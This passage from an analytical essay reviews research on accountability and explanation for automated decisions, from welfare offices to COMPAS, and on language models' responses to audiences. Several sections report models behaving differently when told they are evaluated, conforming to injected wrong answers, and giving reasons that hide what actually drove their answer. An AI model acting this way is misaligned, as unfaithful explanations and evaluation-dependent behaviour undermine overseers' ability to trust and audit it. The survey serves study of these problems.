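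Lazar rejects the common argument that accuracy matters more than understanding, which holds that a patient would take a mysterious treatment that works over a well-understood one that works less well. He answers that medicine has randomised trials, doctors whom patients have reason to trust, and interests that patients and doctors share. A welfare office that investigates its applicants mostly lacks these. He adds that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and benign dictator. His case for accountability would therefore hold even if accountability didn't discipline decision-makers or improve their decisions. He does claim that illegitimate power is unlikely to be used wisely in the long run, but he gives no evidence.

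Pamuk calls Lazar's approach "forensic" because it checks conduct against established rules, such as those on discrimination and due process. She contrasts this with accountability to a principal who can set the criteria herself. The label fits only part of his 2022 argument, because he also bases authority on the community's authorisation and wants the value judgements in a system's design made public so that people can object to them. The two differ more over what an audience should ask first, since Lazar would start with whether officials stayed within their powers and Pamuk with whether the resulting winners and losers are acceptable.

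### The model as a stand-in for an accountable actor

So far the people around the system have had to give the account. *Follow the Norm* proposes treating a language model as a "proxy actor" and judging its stated rationale as if the model were accountable. It offers this as an auditing method and does not claim that the model is a person or deserves blame. Starting from Bovens, it argues that a forum judges an official by the account she offers because it cannot observe her mind, and that it can judge a model's account in the same way. Even a post hoc rationale may reveal which norms the model has picked up from its training data. The rationale would also give an applicant something definite to contest.

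This argument is partly sound. If a language model in a welfare office regularly justified investigations by pointing to applicants' neighbourhoods, the city would have good reason to inspect its training and instructions, whatever had produced each recommendation. But the comparison with an official omits most of what makes her account valuable, which is that a forum can question her, compare her answers with her files and punish her for lying, and she knows this when she speaks. The proposal also includes evidence that changing a model's instructions can reverse the kind of reasons it gives, so a deployer could get respectable reasons by instructing the model to give them. A coherent rationale for a harmful action is also harder to contest than a confused one.

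Treating the model as an actor can also draw attention away from the people responsible. Cooper and colleagues object even to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms", because it places responsibility on the technology rather than on those who develop, own or operate it. They repeat a comparison by their co-author, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who likened blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting.

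Explanations may make this worse. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that people blame agents partly for the reasons on which they act, so a system that appears to offer reasons will look like a proper target for blame. Earlier experiments had found that people blame programs that make bail decisions about as much as they blame human judges. The paper infers the effect of explanations from research on blame in general, and did not compare reactions to the same decision with and without an explanation.

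Lima and colleagues expect blame to shift to the affected people as well. If a letter tells an applicant what she could have done differently, an observer may think she had control over the outcome. A company that wanted to avoid blame could therefore choose explanations that emphasise either the program's reasons or the applicant's conduct. Lima and colleagues recommend models that people can understand directly, such as a short scorecard, over explanations that developers add afterwards, because such models keep attention on the designers' choices.

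Blame can also disappear without anyone trying to shift it. Cooper and colleagues describe how one group may define the task, another choose the type of model, and others train it, select the best version and monitor it in use. Many developers start from a general-purpose model that another company has trained. If a language model recommends too many investigations of single mothers, any one or several of these steps could be the cause.

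Designers can also use a system's error rate as an excuse. If they announced a rate of 6% and the model meets it, they can call each wrongful investigation an expected error. Nobody then has to answer for any of them, even though someone decided that 6% was acceptable.

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026) distinguishes two things outsiders need to understand about a government decision: the reasons and evidence behind it, and which official or institution is responsible for it. A model's rationale may help with the reasons but does not identify who is responsible. For that, Lazar asks for an audit trail that shows what each person contributed and who authorised them to do it. Cooper and colleagues think tracing harm through models built from other companies' components is difficult but technically possible. A city would have to require such records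 when it buys a system, since they may be impossible to reconstruct after something goes wrong.

### Whether machines face a double standard

A defender of automated decisions can reply that human minds are opaque too. We never know for certain why a caseworker distrusted an application, and she may have come up with her written reasons after deciding. If we accept her decisions anyway, it seems unfair to reject a program's decisions for the same faults. Lazar considers this objection to his own view, citing work by John Zerilli and colleagues on whether people hold algorithms to a double standard.

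Lazar rejects such a gloomy view of human reasoning. His better answer, which doesn't depend on rejecting it, is that an institution can explain a decision without knowing anyone's private thoughts. It can show which procedure the official followed, what evidence she used, whether she treated similar cases alike and whether she had the authority to decide. He thinks deployers could in principle meet the same demands for an automated system.

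The reply about human opacity shows that a critic cannot dismiss a program merely because its reasons are post hoc while accepting every official's reasons at face value. Requiring complete knowledge of the inner process would rule out human decisions as well as automated ones. For a model such as Smart Check, the comparison may even favour the machine, because people can calculate exactly what produced the score.

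But the reply that officials' explanations are as unreliable as a program's addresses only the fifth condition, whether the account comes from the process that made the decision. Expecting to defend a decision can improve it even if the official can't explain it accurately afterward. A caseworker who expects an appeal may read the file twice and notice that two addresses belong to the same building. She may later misremember why she approved the claim, but the extra care still improved her decision. The unreliability of her explanation doesn't show that the program took similar care.

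The reply also leaves out the difference in scale. An office with 50 caseworkers has 50 sets of hidden prejudices, which may partly cancel out, and an applicant treated badly by one caseworker may do better with another. If the office replaces their judgement with a single model, an error in it can affect every similar applicant in the same way, and so can a correction. The harm from an error could be greater even if the model were no more opaque than the average caseworker.

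Even if a scoring model were as opaque as a caseworker, it would be easier to test. A tester can run the same application through the model thousands of times with only the nationality changed, whereas a caseworker would remember the first attempt. Caputo suggests, more speculatively, that advances in AI research may eventually allow checks on the substance of decisions that are impossible with human administrators. Being able to check more would be a reason to demand more of programs than of people.

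## Simulated audits of the justifications given to affected people

An applicant usually sees only her own decision and any reasons given for it, unlike a tester with access to the model. Advocates of a legal right to explanation often hope that these reasons will help her, or someone acting for her, notice an unfair system. *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023) tested that hope by simulating a deployer whose goal is to defend every decision, however it was made.

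### A deployer that defends every decision

The simulation used records that the news organisation ProPublica had published about 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS, the program that American courts use before trial, had scored them in 2013 and 2014, and the records show who reoffended within two years. Zhou and Joachims removed ordinary traffic offences and some incomplete cases, which left 6,172 people. They treated 4,937 of these as public records that anyone could consult. The other 1,235 were test cases, which four systems labelled low-risk or high-risk:

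- The original system used COMPAS's own labels.
- The race-based system sorted defendants by race and labelled the same share of them high-risk as COMPAS did.
- The perfect system labelled as high-risk exactly those people who went on to reoffend.
- The random system gave out labels by chance, again in COMPAS's proportions.

A justification had to be short, citing at most two facts about the defendant (three in a second round). These could concern his criminal history and current charge, but not his race, sex or age. The justification had to fit his record and support the label he received. He also had to be able to check it in the public records, where people who shared those facts must have reoffended significantly more or less often than arrested people in general.

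Many real refusal letters would not meet these rules. Each justification reported a real pattern in the public records and passed checking, but under the race-based system all of them were post hoc and had nothing to do with why a defendant got his label.

### What one defendant can learn

The table shows how many of the 1,235 decisions the deployer could justify with no more than two facts.

| System | Decisions it could justify | Share |
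|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,130 | 91% |
| Race-based | 1,089 | 88% |
| Perfect | 1,132 | 92% |
| Random | 1,028 | 83% |

For 846 defendants, or 68%, the deployer could have justified either label. Any system, even one that assigned labels at random, could have given these defendants an acceptable justification. The differences between the systems come entirely from the other 389 defendants, for whom the deployer could have justified only one label. Allowing a third fact raised the shares by less than half a percentage point.

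Suppose a defendant thinks the system is equally likely to be race-based or perfect. He receives a justification and confirms it in the public records. If he is a typical test case, the chance that the system is race-based falls from 50% to 49%, because 1,089 / (1,089 + 1,132) = 0.49. Even though he checked the justification correctly, he learned almost nothing about the system. If the deployer can't offer him any justification, the chance rises only to 59%, because even the perfect system left 103 people without one.

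A deployer that replaced the race-based system with a perfect one could justify only 43 more decisions out of 1,235. If each person in its audience looks only at their own case, having to give every one of them a checkable reason creates almost no incentive for the deployer to improve its decisions.

The result also limits *Follow the Norm*'s proposal to treat even a post hoc rationale as evidence of a model's norms. The proposal may work when a language model writes both the recommendation and the reasons. But in the simulation, a separate program supplied the justifications, and it found acceptable ones for the race-based system almost as often as for the perfect one. An audience would have learned which reasons the deployer considered respectable, but nothing about how the system sorted people.

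### When the audience can see every case

In a second experiment, Zhou and Joachims made all the test cases, labels and justifications public so that auditors could look for contradictions among them. They counted the contradictions using measures from *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022). The most useful measure is sufficiency.

Dasgupta and colleagues describe a program that labels a landscape photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra. If a zebra is enough to justify the label, every photograph with a zebra should get it, including one where the program's explanation is a baobab tree. To calculate sufficiency, an auditor takes the justification given to one person, finds everyone it fits, and calculates the share of them who got the same decision. The system's score is the average of these shares.

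Suppose an office tells a defendant that he is high-risk because he has two prior convictions. Of the ten people with two prior convictions, the system labelled seven high-risk, so the justification scores 0.7. Each of the seven could check it and find nothing wrong. The other three, whom the system labelled low-risk, may have received different reasons, so nobody would notice the contradiction until someone compared all ten files.

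A related measure, consistency, compares only people who received the same justification. All seven got the same label, so their consistency score would be a perfect 1 and would not reveal this contradiction.

The simulation produced contradictions under every system. With up to three facts allowed, sufficiency was 0.67 for the original system, 0.62 for the race-based one, 0.67 for the perfect one and 0.50 for the random one. An auditor could have identified the random system, but the race-based system scored only slightly below the perfect one.

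Even the perfect system scored poorly because people who share two or three facts often go on to behave differently, and a short justification leaves out whatever distinguishes them. A low score can therefore mean either that the deployer is hiding something or only that its justifications are short. Zhou and Joachims found no intuitive threshold for telling these cases apart. A pass mark of 0.65 would have failed the race-based system and passed the original and perfect ones, but choosing that mark would have required already knowing which system was which.

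#### Auditors with their own hypotheses

Auditors did better when they stopped relying on the deployer's justifications. Zhou and Joachims simulated auditors who suspected that race mattered and built their own justifications, which could cite race as well as the other facts. These auditors then compared how well their own justifications and the deployer's fitted the decisions.

| System | Sufficiency without race | Sufficiency with race |
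|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Race-based | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Perfect | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The jump for the race-based system is easy to see. Auditors could find it without any explanation from the deployer, since they need only the facts of the cases and the decisions. Zhou and Joachims conclude that access to this information may be more useful for auditing than a right to an explanation.

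However, all four scores rose at least slightly, so a rise does not prove discrimination. Allowing another fact also makes justifications more specific. Under the original system, the share of people with a unique justification rose from about 4% to 8%. A justification that fits only one person scores a perfect 1 but reveals no pattern.

The race-based system was also easy to detect because it used only race. A system that gave race a small weight among many factors would presumably produce a smaller jump, perhaps no larger than the one for the original system. And the auditors had to suspect that race played a role and have data on it. In Amsterdam, someone who never thought to check full-time parents would have missed the gap for them even if every case had been published.

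### Isolated recipients and pooled cases

Affected people sometimes manage to pool their cases. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with a non-profit that helps Uber drivers request their personal data. The 258 British drivers who volunteered their data had made more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

Until 2023, Uber took a fixed percentage of each fare. It then introduced "dynamic" pricing in London, which let the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary independently. Drivers could not see what a passenger had paid, and Uber barred them from asking, so no driver could work out Uber's cut from a trip. An Uber spokesman had said that the company's share had "remained stable for many years". The pooled records showed that Uber's median cut rose in the year after the change, and that its cut on some trips reached 50%. Most drivers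 earned less per hour.

The drivers were volunteers, so their figures may not represent all Uber drivers. Some of the changes seen after the new pricing began may also have had other causes. But the drivers no longer had to trust the company's account of its average cut, and they could choose measures that mattered to them, such as pay for time spent waiting.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) found that outsiders can rarely tell whether a deployer has selected its explanations to look good, even when recipients compare the ones they received. That is why it matters that the people who pooled Uber data used records from the company's own systems instead of explanations. The paper recommends standardising how deployers produce explanations rather than trying to detect selection afterwards.

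An audience that sees all the decisions is therefore in a much stronger position than the same people reading their letters separately, and only that audience gives a deployer much reason to fear it when designing a system. But somebody has to assemble it. A refused welfare applicant may not know any others, and may not want strangers to see her file. A court hearing a single appeal may have no more information than she does, but a regulator, a journalist or an organisation like the drivers' can collect cases.

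### How far the simulations reach

Zhou and Joachims used one dataset and one form of justification, which they acknowledge was not a state-of-the-art method of explanation. They suspect that a deployer with more facts to choose from could justify even more decisions, but they did not test this. The 88% and 68% figures come from these records and rules, and a welfare office's could be quite different. Sufficiency scores also depend on who is in the data. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that an explanation of an animal recogniser could safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

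The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes theoretical limits on what any after-the-fact explanation can guarantee an auditor, but adds that such explanations can still be useful in practice.

The simulation involved no real defendants, so Zhou and Joachims assumed that a justification would satisfy its recipient if it was short, relevant and checkable. A real defendant might ask why the office chose those two facts and ignored the rest of his record. The simulated deployer was also malicious by design, so the results show what such a deployer could get away with but not how many deployers try.

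### Reasons checked against the decision

One reply is that Zhou and Joachims tested the wrong kind of reason, because their justifications had to agree with public records but not with how the system made its decisions. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) proposes deriving the stated reasons from the process that made the decision, and tests this on deciding whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial.

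The VERDICT system uses a language model to translate a clinical trial's entry requirements and a patient's record into logical conditions. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, then decides whether the patient is eligible. The reasons given for the decision come from the solver's working. They include what the system assumed where information was missing from the record, and the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

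That last item makes the stated reasons testable. The researchers took patients whom a system had rejected and used another language model to edit their records so that the stated obstacles no longer applied. They discarded edits that a separate model judged invalid, then ran the system again on the edited records. If the stated reasons had produced the rejection, the patient should now qualify.

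When a language model both made the decision and gave its own reasons, removing every obstacle it had stated reversed the patient's rejection in only 26.6% to 65.0% of the valid cases, depending on the system. With VERDICT, the figure was 84.3%. VERDICT also matched the reference decisions slightly more often than its rivals, so its better reasons did not come with lower accuracy. A clinician preferred VERDICT's reasons to one rival's in 13 of 16 cases and to another's in 11 of 16.

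VERDICT's lead over the best rival is uncertain. When the clinician checked a sample of the edited records, only 7 of the 15 for VERDICT were accepted. Correcting for such errors gives VERDICT 80.9% (95% interval 56% to 95%) and the best rival 72.7% (65% to 82%). The lead over the weakest rival, at 24.1%, is clear. All the patient records were synthetic, and there was only one clinician.

The same test would have caught the race-based system from a single case. If an auditor had deleted the prior convictions that supposedly made a defendant high-risk and run the system again, his label would have stayed the same. But the auditor would need to run the system, which a defendant cannot do, and confirm that it was the one in use. The deployer that Zhou and Joachims imagined would also have every reason not to build a system that could pass the test, unlike VERDICT's developers, who built theirs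 to pass and tested it themselves.

Reasons derived this way can also be wrong because the language model misread a requirement or a record, in which case the solver reasons correctly from the wrong conditions. Such misreadings changed 10 of 363 decisions in one test. The researchers warn that reviewers may trust a reason too much because it resembles a formal proof, and so check the underlying evidence less carefully.

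A completely faithful reason may still describe an unfair rule. Medical records often don't mention whether a patient meets some requirement, so someone has to decide what the system should assume. If it treats every undocumented requirement as unmet, it will reject more patients with sparse records, and how much is recorded can depend on a patient's language or insurance. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* acknowledges that this choice is a value judgement, and its experiments did not measure differences between groups of patients. VERDICT's explanations could show each rejected patient which assumption had counted against her, but they would not establish whether the hospital should make that assumption.

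## Experiments on language models that are told who is listening

VERDICT's developers had to build a special system to get reasons that matched its decisions. A deployer that uses a language model to make the recommendation could try something simpler, such as telling the model that someone will review the result. These models learn from text that people wrote for teachers, bosses, judges and strangers, so a model's output might change in some of the ways people's behaviour does when they expect a review.

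People who expect to justify a decision to an audience may think through likely objections, adopt the audience's view, or defend what they have already decided. Researchers have looked for something like each of these responses in language models, but usually without an audience that would judge the decision. The comparison with people therefore rests on experiments mostly designed for other purposes.

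### Five descriptions of who was watching

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates on whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. In each debate, four agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 exchanged 40 messages over ten rounds. The agents' instructions differed only in a "critical notice" about who was watching, which had five versions, each used in 20 debates.

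They measured variety of vocabulary with the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The dog saw the cat" has five words, four of them different, so its ratio is 0.8. They then calculated the percentage change in the ratio from the first round to the last. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60, for example, is a change of +20%.

| What the notice told the agents | Change in vocabulary variety | Average message length (characters) |
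|---|---|---|
| University researchers are observing, recording and evaluating you | +24.9% | 1,205 |
| The same, without mentioning a university | +24.2% | 1,208 |
| An automated AI system is evaluating you, and no humans are watching | +22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is watching, and you are completely isolated | +20.6% | 1,198 |
| University researchers are your audience, but nobody is monitoring or evaluating you | +17.7% | 1,239 |

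Vocabulary differed significantly between only two of the notices, the one describing evaluation by university researchers and the one describing an audience that did not evaluate. The 4.3-percentage-point gap between evaluation by researchers and complete isolation could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a model uses a more varied vocabulary when told it is being watched than when told it isn't.

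Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also argue that human evaluators have a stronger effect than an AI evaluator. They base this on the AI evaluator's result falling in the middle, but that result did not differ significantly from any of the others. They report that two separate runs of the debates produced almost identical averages. For three of the four notices they repeated, the averages matched to a tenth of a percentage point. Individual debates varied so much that averages of 20 would usually differ by a point or two, so such a close match is surprising for independent runs.

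The result for message length is statistically much stronger. Agents wrote longer messages under the notice describing an audience that did not evaluate them than under any other notice, but only by about 3%.

Neither measure shows whether the agents reasoned better. A model can defend the same claim in more varied words, and a longer message may add nothing to the argument. The type-token ratio also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so it can rise just because later messages are shorter. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo acknowledge that the ratio does not measure the quality of an argument. When they read the messages, they found that the agents discussed the same philosophical positions at a similar level under every notice. Agents under evaluation tended to number their points and use bold headings, while the isolated agents wrote more flowing prose.

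The researchers also did not measure any decision that could have been right or wrong. If a welfare office's model responded to a notice in the same way, the same applicants would still be investigated, but a supervisor might see recommendations in neatly numbered points and think the model had considered them more carefully.

Models may act differently when their instructions suggest that someone is testing them. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo consider this a serious problem for audits, but their own evidence concerns only style. They tested one model, and a debate about the nature of AI may have made it unusually sensitive to a notice about evaluating AI.

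### Adopting a view stated in the prompt

Suppose a caseworker tells a language model that she thinks a claim is fraudulent, her colleague tells it that he thinks the same claim is honest, and both ask whether the claim is fraudulent. If the model gives them different answers, it is doing something like conforming to a known audience.

In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to gravity. Each prompt began with a user's opinion and ended with a yes-or-no question. In half of the prompts, the user also asked for reasons that supported or challenged her opinion.

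The researchers wrote each prompt in opposing versions. One user believes that gravity makes objects fall, for example, and another believes that it doesn't. Some of the questions match the user's belief and others contradict it. A model that ignored these beliefs would agree with the user half the time, and so would a model that answered "yes" to everything. Agreement more than half the time would therefore suggest that the stated belief had influenced the answer.

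Adas and colleagues conclude that models can reinforce a user's biases and that explicit instructions can steer them even on factual questions. The prompts in which the user only states her opinion are the better comparison with human conformity, because a model that supplies supporting reasons on request may just be following instructions. Because every prompt included a request for a brief explanation, the experiment can't show whether having to explain an answer makes a model conform more or less.

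#### The same answer with no speaker

When a model adopts a view from its prompt, who holds that view may matter little. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six small open models multiple-choice questions, then inserted some text and asked again. In the main tests, the text repeated six times the wrong answer that each model had rated most likely, and the researchers changed only who appeared to be giving it.

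| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, with no answer | 19.7% |
| The wrong answer six times, from nobody in particular | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer from named people who sound fairly sure | 66.8% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

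Attributing the wrong answer to ordinary people did not make it more influential than leaving it unattributed. Attributing it to an expert panel added 12.9 percentage points, but this fell to 2.1 points when two of the models were tested with the answer options hidden. A wrong answer in what looked like a retrieved reference was about as influential as one attributed to the experts. Models abandoned 67.7% of their correct answers even when the wrong answer came from a "corrupted log".

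The models also corrected 63.1% of their initial mistakes when the inserted lines gave the correct answer with no speaker. Hu and Qu suggest that models treat a repeated statement as evidence, and give it more weight when it appears to come from an expert or a reference work.

This differs from Tetlock's finding that people moved towards the views of someone they expected to face. Hu and Qu's speakers offered answers but were not going to judge the model's. Their experiment is still a warning for anyone testing conformity to an audience. If an office tells its model that a supervisor suspects fraud and the model recommends more investigations, the word "fraud" may have had more effect than the supervisor.

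On average, models gave their new wrong answers a probability of 0.92. When the researchers asked for reasons, the models usually cited the content of the question and did not mention the inserted lines. Someone who read only the explanation would be unlikely to discover what had changed the answer.

The six models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which makes them much smaller than the leading commercial systems. Larger models may be less susceptible, but among the three Qwen models tested, susceptibility rose with size.

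### Asking for an explanation

A language model writes its output one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. A reason the model gives can therefore affect its choice only if the model writes the reason first or gets a chance to revise the choice. But the request for a reason is already in the instructions in either case, and might affect the choice by itself.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between pairs of gambles. They asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a brief mathematical explanation. They compared the choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. For example, this agent would choose a 70% chance of $100, which has an expected payoff of $70, over $65 for certain.

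Asking for an explanation changed the models' choices, especially in conversational models. When asked for a one-sentence explanation, most conversational models made choices closer to the imaginary agent's. When asked for a mathematical explanation, they often moved away again, perhaps because they wrote more without calculating better. Claude Haiku 4.5's choices became less like the agent's with either kind of explanation.

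Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, made more stable choices. More than half of them, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose in much the same way whatever explanation the researchers requested. A model that already works through each choice may benefit less from being asked for reasons.

This is better evidence about decisions than the debates provide, because Ge and colleagues measured what the models chose. A deployer that asks a conversational model for a short reason may change the model's decision. The new decision is not necessarily better, since a person who can't afford to go home with nothing may sensibly take the certain $65.

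The order of the options strongly affected the conversational models' choices, and no attitude to risk justifies choosing a gamble because it comes first. If asking for reasons reliably weakened this effect, that would be a clearer sign of improvement than a higher expected payoff.

The comparison with accountable people is limited in other ways too. Ge and colleagues built their test from only three basic pairs of gambles. They also recruited 360 people to choose between the same gambles, but did not give them every kind of explanation request. They did not separate explaining before a choice from explaining after it, and they did not tell any model that anyone would question or judge its explanation.

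### Giving a model longer to reason

Pre-emptive self-criticism takes effort, so a model that reasons for longer might make fewer mistakes of judgement. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* with seven models and 30 management scenarios covering six well-known biases. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a detail that should not affect the decision.

In the anchoring scenarios, for instance, this detail was an irrelevant number, which tends to pull people's estimates towards it. Kraishan measured how far the detail shifted a model's answer, as a share of the answer scale's range. If the average answer on an 11-point scale moved from 5 to 6.6, the score would be 1.6 / 10 = 0.16. The score is positive if the answer moved in the direction typical of people and negative if it moved the other way.

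Anchoring affected every model, with an average score of 0.163. Reasoning models were no less biased overall than comparable models that answered directly. Ignoring direction, their shifts were 0.031 larger on average, but the uncertainty range is from 0.010 smaller to 0.074 larger. No model became reliably less biased when it reasoned for longer.

Kraishan had less control over the length of reasoning than he wanted. He set limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. GPT-5.1 averaged 116 to 118 tokens under all three limits. Claude Haiku 4.5's average rose from 437 to 620, while DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model often exceeded the lowest limit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about much longer reasoning. It also used only five scenarios for each bias, which makes small improvements hard to detect.

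One adjustment appeared to help a little. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell in all five scenarios, by an average of 0.015. That is about a tenth of the original effect, and it was not quite statistically significant. If the reduction is real, directing a model's attention to a specific problem may be more useful than letting it write more.

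That would fit the human experiments on dilution, in which extra effort sometimes made judgements worse. Self-criticism requires looking for objections, and a long chain of reasoning may contain none. Kraishan did not ask his models to imagine a critic, so his results leave open whether that would help.

His results also show the risk of checking only for human mistakes. People often choose differently when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. The models' choices changed too, but in the opposite direction, with an average score of -0.336. An auditor who checked only for the human pattern would conclude that the models were unbiased, even though the wording affected their choices a good deal.

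### Reasons that fit a verdict

Defensive bolstering is harder to test in a model, because its text doesn't show when it settled on an answer. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) approached this problem in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* by altering the model's internals.

Lu and colleagues recorded a language model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers, while the model supported or opposed 175 statements about values. They found the direction in which the numbers varied most, and a state's position along it closely tracked the model's verdict. They could then push the state towards "yes" or "no" while the model answered other questions.

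The push changed the model's reasoning as well as its answers. To support the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it described their differences when the researchers pushed it towards "no" and their shared classification when they pushed it towards "yes". The statements about toads and frogs could all be true, and only the model's choice of which to include depended on the verdict.

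This also happened when the model wrote its reasoning before its answer. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a reason led to a decision just because it comes first. One-sided reasons might be hard to spot in the debatable cases that matter most in a welfare office. When Lu and colleagues asked the model to evaluate controversial statements, about two thirds of its arguments still counted as sound under the strongest push towards opposition, and just over a third under the strongest push towards support.

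The resemblance to human bolstering is only partial. Tetlock's participants bolstered their views only when they had both committed to them and had an audience, whereas Lu and colleagues imposed the verdict on the model and gave it no audience. They ran their main tests on one 14-billion-parameter model, although they report finding a similar internal direction in others.

#### Reasoning before the verdict and justification after it

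In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) compared the reasoning a model writes before its verdict with the justification it gives the reader. They collected both texts from nine models on 200 moral dilemmas with no obvious right answer, then tested how well the models could defend each text.

First, a judge model classified the main type of argument in the text, such as an argument from consequences or from an established rule. Each type has standard critical questions. For an argument from consequences, one question is how likely the consequences are. The judge adapted these questions to the dilemma, and the tested model answered them.

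Two judge models then scored the answers on whether their claims were acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion. They agreed in 89.6% of cases on whether a defence failed on at least one criterion, and a human reviewer settled the rest.

The models defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications. The gap was about 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for most criteria. When the judges scored individual answers, relevance was almost perfect for both texts, so there was hardly any gap. OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, so this comparison covers only the other eight models.

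The type of argument changed more noticeably. Depending on the model, the reasoning and the justification used different types in about 20% to 42% of dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning texts but 16% of the justifications. A model might, for instance, weigh an applicant's privacy against fairness to other claimants and then tell the reader only that an investigation could save money. Both considerations may be valid, but the reader would be questioning a different argument from the one in the reasoning. (A single judge model classified the arguments, so some of the changes may be errors in classification.)

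Henselmans and colleagues suggest that text for readers tends to leave out the trade-offs and possible failures that make an argument easier to defend. If so, writing for an audience would make a model's stated argument slightly weaker. However, they name several other possible causes of the gap:

- When a model defended its reasoning, it could see both the reasoning and the justification. When it defended its justification, it could see only the justification. The researchers did not run a version that removed this advantage.
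- The reasoning was usually 1.5 to 5 times as long as the justification, which gave the judges more material to accept. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its reasoning better even though the text that represented it was shorter than the justification.
- For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning, which may misrepresent it.
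- Two models did not have a separate reasoning stage, so the researchers prompted them to write one. Llama 3.3 often ignored the required format, and the judges then scored a mixture of both texts.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped judge the answers and was also one of the models under test. GPT-5.4 had both roles too. Its scores for Claude's defences were similar to Claude's own on the criterion where Claude failed most, which makes simple favouritism less likely.

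The scoring may also penalise reasonable concessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed at least one criterion in 54.8% of its defences, compared with 1.0% for GPT-5.4. Low-scoring defences contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps", and models often lost marks for narrowing their original claim under questioning. Narrowing a claim is sometimes evasive and sometimes the right response to a good objection, and Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish the two. A high score may therefore reflect a sound argument or a refusal to concede, and such a refusal is close to defensive bolstering.

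The comparison does not assess the verdict itself. The dilemmas had no agreed answers, so a well-defended verdict was not necessarily a better one. The researchers also did not test whether either text reflected what had produced the verdict.

### A test that would separate the three responses

None of these experiments varies both whether the model is told the audience's views and whether the demand for a justification comes before the decision. Researchers could fairly easily vary both, and could also use a task with correct answers, unlike the political questions Tetlock asked people.

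Suppose they wrote several thousand fictional welfare applications and decided in advance which ones contained evidence that merited investigation. A model would have to decide whether to investigate each application under one of four conditions:

1. It learns nothing about a reviewer.
2. It learns that a reviewer will question its decision, but not what the reviewer thinks.
3. It learns that the reviewer is mainly worried about missed fraud.
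4. It learns that the reviewer is mainly worried about needless investigations.

In half of the trials, the researchers would tell the model about the reviewer before giving it the application. In the other half, the model would read the application and record a decision first, and the researchers would then tell it about the reviewer and let it revise. Where there was no reviewer, they would just ask it to check its decision. This makes eight combinations. If each trial started a new session, the model would have no memory of earlier trials, so the researchers could run every application through all eight.

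The three human responses would leave different patterns in the decisions.

| Response | Pattern that would suggest it |
|---|---|
| Pre-emptive self-criticism | Decisions are more accurate with early notice of a reviewer whose views are unknown than with no reviewer, and late notice helps less |
| Conformity to the audience | The model investigates more people for the reviewer worried about fraud and fewer for the other, whatever the evidence in the file |
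| Defensive bolstering | After recording a wrong decision, the model corrects it less often when it learns about a reviewer than when it only has to check again |

The researchers would have to count missed fraud and needless investigations separately, because telling the model that its reviewer is worried about fraud might change which mistakes it makes without reducing their number.

The existing experiments suggest several controls. Every notice should be about the same length, since neutral reminders nearly doubled the share of correct answers that Hu and Qu's models abandoned. Some prompts should raise the concern about missed fraud without attributing it to anyone, to separate the reviewer's influence from the wording's. Others should ask for reasons without mentioning a reviewer, because Ge and colleagues found that asking for reasons can by itself change a choice. The researchers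 should also fix whether the model writes its reasons before or after its decision, and record how much it reasons.

Adding irrelevant details to some applications would test for the dilution effect. If telling the model about a reviewer early made it more accurate on short files but less accurate on cluttered ones, accountability would be both helping and harming its judgment, as it can with people.

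The test would need to be large. If early notice raised accuracy from 80% to 83%, 3,000 applications in each condition would make the difference about three times its standard error, even without the extra precision from using the same applications in every condition. With 20 applications per condition, the same difference could not be distinguished from chance. The researchers would also need to try several wordings of each notice and more than one model. A deployer that relied on the result would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the wording or the model.

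## Legal duties to give reasons, applied to automated decisions

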